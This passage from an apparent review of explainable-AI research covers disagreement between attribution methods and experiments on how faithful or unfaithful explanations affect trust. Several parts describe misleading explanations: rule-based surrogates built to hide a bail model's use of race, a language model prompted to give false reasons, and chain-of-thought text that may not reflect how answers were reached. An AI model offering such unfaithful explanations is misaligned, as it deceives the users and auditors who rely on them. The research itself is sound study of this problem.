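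Even a sound planted test uses an artificial rule, and a method that finds a watermark might still miss a subtle combination of features. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try their chosen method on a model with a known rule before they use it on the real model.

Comparing explanations with human experts' judgments doesn't establish whether the explanations describe the model correctly. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark on which seven saliency methods performed significantly worse than radiologists. The methods may have misdescribed the models, or the models may have used parts of the image that radiologists ignore.

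### Six ways to measure disagreement

Many people who work with models compare explanations with one another because they have no decisive test. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies who all used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-two of them said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction.

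Krishna and colleagues asked the people they interviewed what counts as a disagreement between explanations. All but one said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, so a difference in the numbers means little. Instead, 21 people compared which features came top, 19 compared whether each feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 compared the order of the top features. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

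The paper turns these answers into six measures. The made-up lists below, from two methods explaining the same loan refusal, show how the measures work. A plus sign means the feature counted towards refusal.

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | past bankruptcy (+) | past bankruptcy (−) |
| 2 | low income (+) | short credit history (+) |
| 3 | short credit history (+) | low savings (+) |
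| 4 | low savings (+) | low income (+) |
| 5 | recent job change (+) | recent job change (+) |

Four of the measures look only at the top features, here the top three. The other two compare the order of all five.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
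| Sign agreement | share that also have the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 0.8 |

Bankruptcy and short history are in both top threes, but neither matches in both position and sign. Bankruptcy has the same position but opposite signs, and short history has the same sign but different positions. For the rank correlation, the positions differ by 2 for income and by 1 each for history and savings. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the standard formula for five items gives 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7. For the last measure, the lists reverse only two of the ten pairs, income with history and income with savings.

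The same two lists therefore agree almost completely by one measure and not at all by another. The opposite signs for bankruptcy come from a real case. One interviewee had seen explanations from two methods, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and one in which it counted against denial, and would have trusted the model's prediction only with the first.

### Results for tables, text and images

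Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to four public datasets. Two were tables, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has twenty for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were a collection of news articles and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they explained predictions on 1,449 photographs from a related collection.

The six explanation methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The paper reports eight models but describes ten: a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model for each tabular dataset, plus one network for text and one for images. The gradient methods don't work on tree models, so the comparison on those covered only LIME and SHAP.

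For the neural network trained on COMPAS, the methods agreed somewhat more on which five of the seven features were most important than on the ranks or signs of those features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for at least some defendants, so the two methods' orders were closer to opposite than to identical. The methods disagreed more on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because its twenty features can be ordered in more ways.

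Among gradient methods, there was consistent agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and between gradients multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair computes slopes and the second computes slopes weighted by the applicant's values, which is the difference of scale described in the previous section. At least some of the measured disagreement is therefore between methods that compute different quantities.

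Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods disagreed about as much for the neural network as for the logistic regression, or more. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods may each make different errors. This may be part of the reason, but complexity is unlikely to explain the cases where disagreement was just as strong for the logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the features.

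The methods disagreed most on text. The measures compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence in the collection. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same position in both lists. This may overstate the disagreement, because two lists that are identical except for a shift of one place would score zero for position. Feature agreement, which ignores position, reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient methods.

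On images, LIME and SHAP rated patches of neighbouring pixels, and 95 per cent of their top patches were the same. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad rated single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that agreement may depend on how finely a method divides the image. But the two pairs also used different methods, so this comparison can't show whether the methods or the use of patches rather than pixels caused the difference in agreement.

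These results don't give a single rate of disagreement, because the rate depends on the measure, the number of features and the pair of methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share the same settings, including the baseline and the way they alter inputs. Much of the reported disagreement is between methods that don't. Plain gradients and SHAP, for instance, calculate different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

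*GRANITE* (2026) also narrows the definition of disagreement. It counts two attributions as disagreeing only if they describe the same kind of behaviour but differ in how they remove features or handle combinations of features. It then looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree, and where the user's choice of method therefore matters less.

### How practitioners settle disagreements

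In the interviews, 21 of the 25 data scientists (84 per cent) said they had often encountered some form of disagreement between explanations. To find out how people deal with it, Krishna and colleagues ran a separate online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants and said which explanation they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants saw some disagreement in almost every pair, but this does not show how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues chose the pairs to show different levels of agreement.

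When SHAP was one of two disagreeing explanations, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. They chose gradients multiplied by the input only 7 per cent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in about a quarter they said that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data. People who choose by intuition pick the more plausible explanation, so a model that relies on something unexpected will seem more sensible to them than it is.

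Nineteen of the participants described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements between explanations in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the easiest one to run. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements. Two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful, which is right in principle, but tests of faithfulness can conflict. Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners have no established and principled approach. That is a fair reading, but for this question it is based on the answers of 14 people.

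*XALIGN* (2026) is a visual tool for comparing rules and attributions that describe the same model. It treats disagreement between them as information about the model instead of a fault. This could help a data scientist see that one explanation covers a wider range of cases than another, but they would still have to judge whether either is faithful.

People who use only one explanation may also not notice when something is wrong. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use an explanation tool on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so plots of the curves show exactly what the model does.

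Kaur and colleagues had added problems to the data that six other data scientists had described as common in their work. For example, they changed the age of one in ten of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants found this problem. Three noticed that two features held the same information about education, and one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. Participants did better on broader questions, and ten saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today.

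In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a standard tutorial. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even though they recognised that parts of it looked suspicious. They still leaned that way when Kaur and colleagues showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though experienced participants did so less. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts.

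This problem arose even with the additive model, whose plots are faithful by construction, so better explanation methods would not remove it. The first study's task was also harder than normal work in one respect, because participants had to judge an unfamiliar model and dataset that someone else had prepared. Neither Kaur and colleagues nor Krishna and colleagues measured the faithfulness of explanations in a system that an organisation was using, so we can't tell from their results how often a practitioner's choice of explanation led to a bad decision.

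### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, try to prevent disagreement by changing the model. Normal training adjusts a network to reduce its prediction errors. Their method adjusts it to reduce a combined quantity:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanations.

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much agreement matters. Disagreement is high when the attributions from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients correlate poorly in size and order. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose these two methods because the training procedure needs explanations that change smoothly as the network changes.

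They tested the method on three tabular datasets. On California house prices, with λ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent on data outside the training set. Agreement also improved between methods not used in training, rising from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME. Accuracy fell, by less than two percentage points on an electricity-price dataset, but the networks remained more accurate than logistic regression. This comparison matters because a developer who could accept the accuracy of logistic regression would do better to use it, as it is easy to explain.

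Explanation methods can agree without being faithful to the model. Two methods that always listed the features in alphabetical order would agree perfectly, but their lists would contain no information about how the model works. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that agreement alone doesn't make a model easier to interpret. They value it as a check, and also because the choice of method matters less when the methods give similar answers.

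Explanations can agree without being informative, for example if they all rank features alphabetically. To rule this out, the researchers added random features that could not help the model and counted how often an explanation ranked at least one of them in its top five. This happened in 11.8 per cent of LIME's explanations of the electricity model with normal training and 9.1 per cent with the new method. Random rankings would have put one in the top five in more than 98 per cent of cases. For SmoothGrad on a bank's marketing data, the new method reduced the figure from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

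This answers the objection that the explanations have become empty. It doesn't show that they are faithful, because an explanation could leave out the random features and still rank the real ones incorrectly.

Greater linearity can't be the whole reason the explanations agreed more as λ rose. The networks did become closer to linear, and a single set of weights can describe a linear model everywhere. The explanations might agree partly because the model became easier to describe, which is a better argument for the method. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with another standard technique, agreement hardly improved.

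A data scientist who finds that several explanation methods give the same answer may reasonably take this as a sign that they are right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test their method with users, and say it remains to be seen whether people would judge these models better.

### Choosing the explanation that suits the provider

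The data scientists in these studies mostly wanted to understand their own models. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish such cooperative situations from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things. For example, a refused applicant may want to show that the bank discriminated against her. The bank knows she could use its explanation for this, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to challenge.

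When methods disagree, the bank can choose which explanation to give. Suppose it has both of the made-up lists above and must name two reasons for the refusal. On the first list, the reasons are bankruptcy and low income. On the second, bankruptcy counted against refusal, so the reasons are short credit history and low savings. If income in this region is closely correlated with ethnic origin, the bank will prefer the second list. The applicant receives a letter based on a standard method and cannot tell that another method would have given two different reasons.

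Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can choose a self-serving explanation without being detected, because many different local explanations fit a single decision. At best, an examiner can check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and an honest explanation and a self-serving one can both pass that check. An examiner with enough access to do more wouldn't need the explanation, because they would learn more by testing the model's decisions directly, for instance by changing an applicant's ethnic origin and seeing whether the outcome changes.

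The more explanation methods disagree, the more a provider can gain by switching between them. Krishna and colleagues' figures suggest that switching between LIME and SHAP would gain the provider little for an image but could change the list of features substantially for text. A regulator could prevent such switching by fixing the method and its settings in advance, but the provider would still choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but have different attributions. When two features contain the same information, as the education features did in Kaur and colleagues' data, one model can use the first and another the second. Faithful explanations of the two models would then give different reasons for the same decision.

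While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Bordt and colleagues read the draft as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. This is less than a general duty to explain each decision. They urge lawmakers to decide what explanations should achieve, since other measures may achieve it better. In their view, neither explanations nor regulation can completely force the operator of a black-box model to act in the public interest. If a society wants to allow the operator no discretion, it would have to ban such models and require ones that people can inspect directly.

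## Experiments on trust when the explanation fits the model poorly

An applicant who has been refused a loan cannot check the bank's explanation against the bank's model. A poor fit between the two can lower her trust only if the reasons don't make sense to her, if she is able to judge the decisions and they look wrong, or if someone tells her about the poor fit. Researchers can test whether a poor fit lowers trust, because in an experiment they control the model and can deliberately give it an explanation that fits poorly.

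### Random words and random pixels

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to identify offensive tweets with the help of a classifier. Participants first labelled 15 tweets alone. They then labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar", which were actually the same ones, while seeing the classifier's labels. The study used three classifiers: a neural network that labelled 97 per cent of test tweets correctly, a simplified logistic regression that labelled 76 per cent correctly, and a second neural network of the same kind, trained on reversed labels, that labelled 3 per cent correctly.

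Each classifier came either without an explanation or with four words highlighted in each tweet. High-fidelity explanations highlighted the words that contributed most to the classifier's label, and low-fidelity explanations highlighted words chosen at random. Each participant saw one of the nine combinations, and 286 of the 327 participants gave valid answers.

To check that the highlights differed in fidelity, Papenmeier and colleagues gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers produced the same label as for the whole tweet in at least 97 per cent of cases with the high-fidelity words, and in 72 to 77 per cent with the random words. Guessing would have matched about half the time, so the random highlights were poor explanations but still carried some information about the label. The researchers then measured stated trust with a 19-item questionnaire.

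| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | High-fidelity highlights | Low-fidelity highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Random highlights reduced trust more than faithful ones only for the middle classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the effect of highlights depends on what people expect. The best classifier rarely surprises people until they see the highlights. Even its faithful highlights reflect statistical associations instead of the reasons a person would give, so people are disappointed by both kinds and trust the classifier most without any. The middle classifier mislabels three or four of the 15 tweets, which may lead people to look at the highlights more carefully. Faithful highlights give them at least some idea of why it went wrong, whereas random ones add to the confusion. The worst classifier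 mislabels almost every tweet, and people trust it so little that highlights make no difference.

This account is a conjecture, because the experiment did not measure attention. The middle classifier also differed from the others in more than accuracy. Its faithful highlights may have been easier to understand, because they came directly from the weights of a simple model, while the networks' highlights came from a separate algorithm.

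Trust can also be higher with an explanation than without one. In a loan-approval task, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found average trust of 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. The study did not vary fidelity, but it suggests that four coloured words are too little explanation to raise trust.

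Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, kept the model the same and changed only the explanation. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some participants also saw a neural network's guess, and some of those saw a saliency map with it. The "strong" maps came from the network that made the guess and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. The "spurious" maps came from another network, trained on photographs in which background brightness depended on the person's age, and often highlighted the background as well as the face. The "random" maps were blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to the photograph.

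Chu and colleagues define "trust" as how close a person's guess is to the network's, which is a measure of reliance. Neither type of faulty map reduced it significantly, even for photographs where the network was far off. Participants later rated how easy to understand and how reasonable the explanations were. The average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 for the strong maps, 5.05 for the spurious ones and 4.71 for the random ones, which highlighted blobs beside the face but still scored above the middle of the scale. One participant thought that the network "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

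The maps may still have a real effect. The confidence intervals are compatible with strong maps bringing people's guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the network's and random maps moving them up to 1.48 years further away. Chu and colleagues put these amounts at 30 to 40 per cent of the average distance.

It is also unclear whether participants should have relied less on the network. Its guesses were equally good whichever map came with them, and they reduced people's average error from 10.0 years to 8.4. Participants who saw random maps did about as well, with an average error of 8.7. Someone who took the random map seriously and ignored the network would probably have done worse. But the participants could not know that the map was false. If a faithful map had shown that the network relied on the background, participants who disregarded it in the same way would have missed the fault.

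In a third experiment, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (*Why Would You Suggest That?*, 2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant. The participants saw replies in 11 styles. For two of these styles, the researchers had told the language model to give a deliberately false reason for its suggestion.

When participants rated their trust in each reply separately from 1 to 5, the averages were close to 4 and did not differ significantly between styles of reply. When they ranked replies side by side, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones, but above replies that gave no reason and only claimed to have thought carefully.

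The rankings do not establish that people detect unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful and did not check. A model that has to invent a false reason may also write a strange one, and participants complained about irrelevant information and metaphors in some replies. People normally see one reply at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to everyday use, and the lies did not lower those ratings.

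### Unfaithful explanations that make sense

In all three experiments, the unfaithful explanations probably also looked worse. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept an explanation that looks meaningful but misdescribes the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with models that help judges decide whether to release defendants on bail.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used surrogate models made of if-then rules as explanations. They define fidelity as

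fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(*E*(*x*), *B*(*x*)),

where *B* is the model, *E* the explanation, *x* a defendant drawn from the data, and ℓ a penalty for disagreement, for example 1 if the two give different answers and 0 if they give the same one. With this penalty, a fidelity of 98 per cent means that the explanation and the model agree about 98 defendants in 100. The definition covers only outputs, so it is narrower than faithfulness to what the model computes.

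Lakkaraju and Bastani define an explanation as misleading if people who see it make the wrong decision about whether to trust the model. To determine the right decision, they showed other people the model's actual rules and asked whether they trusted the model.

An explanation with perfect fidelity can provably be misleading. Suppose that all defendants of one race live in one postcode and nobody else lives there. A rule based on the postcode would then agree with a model that uses race in every case, and the rule would look harmless. The two would disagree if a defendant moved into or out of that postcode.

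Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should or should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and failures to appear. It predicted with 83 per cent accuracy whether defendants would flee or commit another crime. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

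| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the first two percentages probably represent one student each. Chance still does not easily explain the gap between 10 and 70 per cent, and the students' written reasons mostly mentioned race and gender. Their judgment was sound given the information they had, since they rejected the model when they could see that it used race and accepted it when the explanation left race out.

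The experiment also comes close to testing the effect of disclosing fidelity. According to the paper, the students received the explanations with their fidelities and a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. If they did read the figures, an accurate figure of 98 per cent did not protect them and may have reassured them. It measured how often the explanation's outputs matched the model's, but the students wanted to know which facts the model used. No group saw a low figure, so the experiment did not show whether people discount an explanation when warned that its fidelity is poor.

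Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores, which show how certain a model is about its output, helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

An explanation can also hide what a system is unable to do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer a question about a picture and give a reason. For half of the items, the researchers gave the system a greyscale version of the picture. The participants always saw the colour version and did not know about the change. The researchers chose only items that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale.

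In one example, a system received a grey photograph of a summer scene and answered that the season was "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The system had no information about colour, so it cannot have got "green" from the picture. It may have guessed that trees are usually green.

Eighty participants saw only the answers, and 80 others also saw the explanations. Both groups rated what the system could do from 1 to 5. Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to help people see that colour was the problem. The table gives the range of average ratings for greyscale items across the four combinations of system and dataset.

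| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.69–1.84 | 1.93–2.36 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.08–2.31 | 2.53–2.95 |
| Recognising materials | 1.71–2.11 | 2.32–2.82 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.83–2.16 | 2.23–2.61 |
| Overall competence | 1.60–1.91 | 1.88–2.21 |

The explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because an explanation that correctly mentions a metal cube is evidence that the system can recognise metal and cubes, but this does not justify the higher rating for colour. The participants' mental models, or ideas of what the system could do, became more favourable but not clearly more accurate. Even participants who saw only the answers rated colour a little below shape.

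The study compared explanations with no explanations, so it did not test whether a faithful explanation would have revealed the fault. An earlier experiment, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), gives some reason to hope that it would. Participants predicted how a system would perform, and when the system was wrong, the accuracy of their predictions was correlated with how much they said they relied on the explanations.

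### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached the answer, but tests have shown that it is not always faithful. Palod and colleagues studied how this text affects people who cannot check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

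The experiment had five conditions with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. Two others also saw the full reasoning text or a summary of it. The remaining two saw an explanation that a different model had written afterwards, which argued only for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| Condition | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
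| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants shown the full reasoning text accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. On problems that participants said they could not solve, the full text raised the share of correct judgments from 46.7 to 58.9 per cent. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but these figures do not support this for the full text.

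The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and the two-sided one reduced it by 7. But each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance could produce differences of that size. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a larger experiment.

Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning text. Yet the argument came from a model that had no part in producing the answer, while the reasoning text came from the model that gave it. The participants seem to have judged which text was clearer, because they could not tell where the answer came from.

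People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning text helpful. They accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found the text unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. The researchers did not control which texts people found helpful, so the harder texts may have come with more wrong answers.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice faults in the text itself. Each of 800 participants read one scenario with an image, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. The researchers introduced one kind of error into sound reasoning by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or adding a detail that was not in the scenario. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error,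 then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning text | Reported an error | Agreement | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who noticed an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. The direction of cause is uncertain, since someone who dislikes the verdict may look harder for a mistake. Missing steps are the most worrying error because they were also the most common when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models, occurring in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the texts.

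The researchers also changed the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". A confident tone made participants less careful. They reported errors in 40.5 per cent of confident texts, compared with 50.4 per cent of hedged ones. Their stated trust hardly changed, at 2.70 for confident texts and 2.56 for hedged ones.

An explanation with these errors can still be faithful, because it may accurately describe muddled reasoning by the model. Readers who catch every contradiction would still accept a made-up explanation that contains none. The experiment probably also overstates how careful readers usually are, because it asked everyone about errors before it asked about trust. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly treats finding a faulty step and trusting the model as separate measures.

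### What people say and what they do

Papenmeier and colleagues found the clearest conflict between stated trust and reliance. They counted how often participants gave up a correct label because the classifier showed the wrong one. With the best classifier, participants did this in 6 per cent of possible cases when they saw no explanation, 17 per cent when they saw random highlights and 36 per cent when they saw faithful ones. Yet the participants who saw no explanation had reported the most trust.

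The best classifier made at most one mistake in each set of tweets, so each person had at most one chance to copy a mistake from it. With about 32 people in each condition, the difference between 6 and 36 per cent is roughly ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues report this difference as significant but call their behavioural results ambiguous and ask for further validation.

They offer an explanation from psychology. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), people agreed to small requests more readily if the request came with a reason, even an empty one. For larger requests, they responded better to an informative reason. People may label tweets without much thought, while a questionnaire makes them reflect. This would explain why highlights of any kind increased reliance, but not why faithful highlights increased it by 30 percentage points and random ones by only 11. The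 faithful words may have been more persuasive because they were often the offensive ones.

Greater reliance can be justified. With faithful highlights, people were also more likely to accept the best classifier's corrections. They changed a wrong label to the right one in 32 per cent of possible cases, compared with 26 per cent without an explanation and 19 per cent with random highlights. Following this classifier more often is a good policy overall because it is right 97 per cent of the time, but the same habit would be harmful with a classifier that made more mistakes.

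Jacovi, Miller and colleagues proposed testing whether trust is warranted by changing the model's quality and seeing whether trust changes with it. Papenmeier and colleagues' trust scores also allow this test. Between the best classifier and the worst, stated trust fell by 1.0 without an explanation, 0.8 with faithful highlights and 0.7 with random ones. The differences between these falls are small and may be noise, but there is no sign that faithful highlights helped people tell a good classifier from a bad one, which they could do without an explanation.

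In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people with experience of the task marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust rating was 8.8 for an AI system with explanations, compared with 7.3 for one without them and 8.4 for their own manual work. The study interprets these ratings, together with the participants' comments, as a strong sign of misplaced trust. The ratings alone don't establish this, because a system that was better than its users would deserve a higher rating than their own work.

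Some measures that researchers call behavioural are closer to records of what people say than of what they do. Park and colleagues treat agreement with a verdict as behaviour, although participants only marked a number on a scale. The law students said they would deploy a bail model, but the result did not affect them. The age guesses and tweet labels are better measures of reliance because they record what people did with the system's advice. The judgments in Palod and colleagues' study are nearly as good, since participants lost money if they accepted a wrong answer.

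### Why trust falls

People may trust a system less after reading an explanation because the explanation fits the model poorly, because it clashes with what they expect, or because they have seen the model make mistakes. Most experiments change two of these at the same time.

A clean test of the first cause would compare a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one that looks equally sensible, while keeping the model's outputs the same. The experiment with the best tweet classifier comes close. Stated trust was 2.7 with both kinds of highlight, and Papenmeier and colleagues argue that neither kind matched human reasoning. In the bail experiment, trust was far higher with the unfaithful explanations than with the most faithful one. None of these experiments shows that a poor fit lowers trust when nothing else reveals it.

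People do trust a model less when its explanation clashes with their expectations, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for bad ones. The law students expected a bail model to ignore race, so they rightly lost trust in it when a faithful explanation showed that it used race. People also lost some trust in the best tweet classifier because its faithful highlights looked odd, although it was almost always right. People have good reason to reject a model that uses information they think it shouldn't, but only if the explanation correctly reports what the model uses. Their expectations about how an explanation should sound are a much weaker guide to whether they should trust the model.

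In the tweet experiment, visible mistakes had the largest effect on stated trust. In the picture experiment, too, most participants gave the system the top rating for colour recognition when it answered correctly and the lowest when it did not. Mistakes can also make people too distrustful. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes three experiments with 219 students who used a simulated decision aid. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. They relied on the aid more if the researchers told them why it might err, for example because shadows from a tree can look like a person. Such an explanation is useful when the aid is reliable, but it could just as easily lead people to excuse the errors of an unreliable one.

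*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* adds that trust in one decision differs from trust in the whole system. A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction can lead readers to trust that prediction, then damage their trust in the system once they discover the mistake.

That correction depends on people finding out that the model is wrong. Anyone can tell that a tweet is not offensive, or see from a colour photograph that the answer about it is wrong. But Palod and colleagues' participants could seldom check a physics answer, and an applicant who is refused a loan may never learn whether she would have repaid it. In such cases people have to judge mainly by how sensible the explanation sounds, which is also the easiest thing for a provider to improve without changing the model.

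## Experiments on people who are given several explanations

Someone who can't tell whether one explanation is faithful may hope to learn more from several. For example, a lender who reads the reasons for a dozen decisions might begin to see how the model works in general. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, mostly with explanations that were accurate or came from standard software.

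### Working out a model from its decisions

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) asked people to imagine that they were private lenders on a crowd-lending site. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would default. Each entry was shaded according to its Shapley value, red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. For instance, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent. Participants could also view more requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100), so the effect of one feature could depend on the others.

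Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a researcher present on a video call, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 several times. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others. A 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

| Stage | With a researcher present | Online |
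|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place the model's prediction for a new request in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly than by guessing. By the end, 63 per cent of the supervised group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the Shapley values.

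Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People overestimate how well they understand things like crossbows or the tides, and lower their estimate when asked to explain them. The effect is weaker for facts and procedures, perhaps because people can tell whether they know a country's capital more easily than whether their explanation of a crossbow is complete. People also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. Shapley values could encourage this mistake, because they give each named feature a number without showing how the features combine.

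Much as the theory predicts, almost half of the supervised group lowered their rating as soon as they had to write an explanation. The online group's ratings didn't drop significantly until participants saw their marks, and that drop is hard to distinguish from ordinary disappointment at a poor result. The online group had also explored the table for only 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 in the supervised group. They had rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any Shapley values, so the explanations can't have caused most of their overconfidence. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the Shapley values improved people's predictions.

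Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. All of them noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged by how much. Some remembered fragments, such as the rule that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Others assumed that a feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction and called the model illogical when it didn't. But a feature's Shapley value can legitimately change from one borrower to the next, as it did for the two loan applicants in the opening section.

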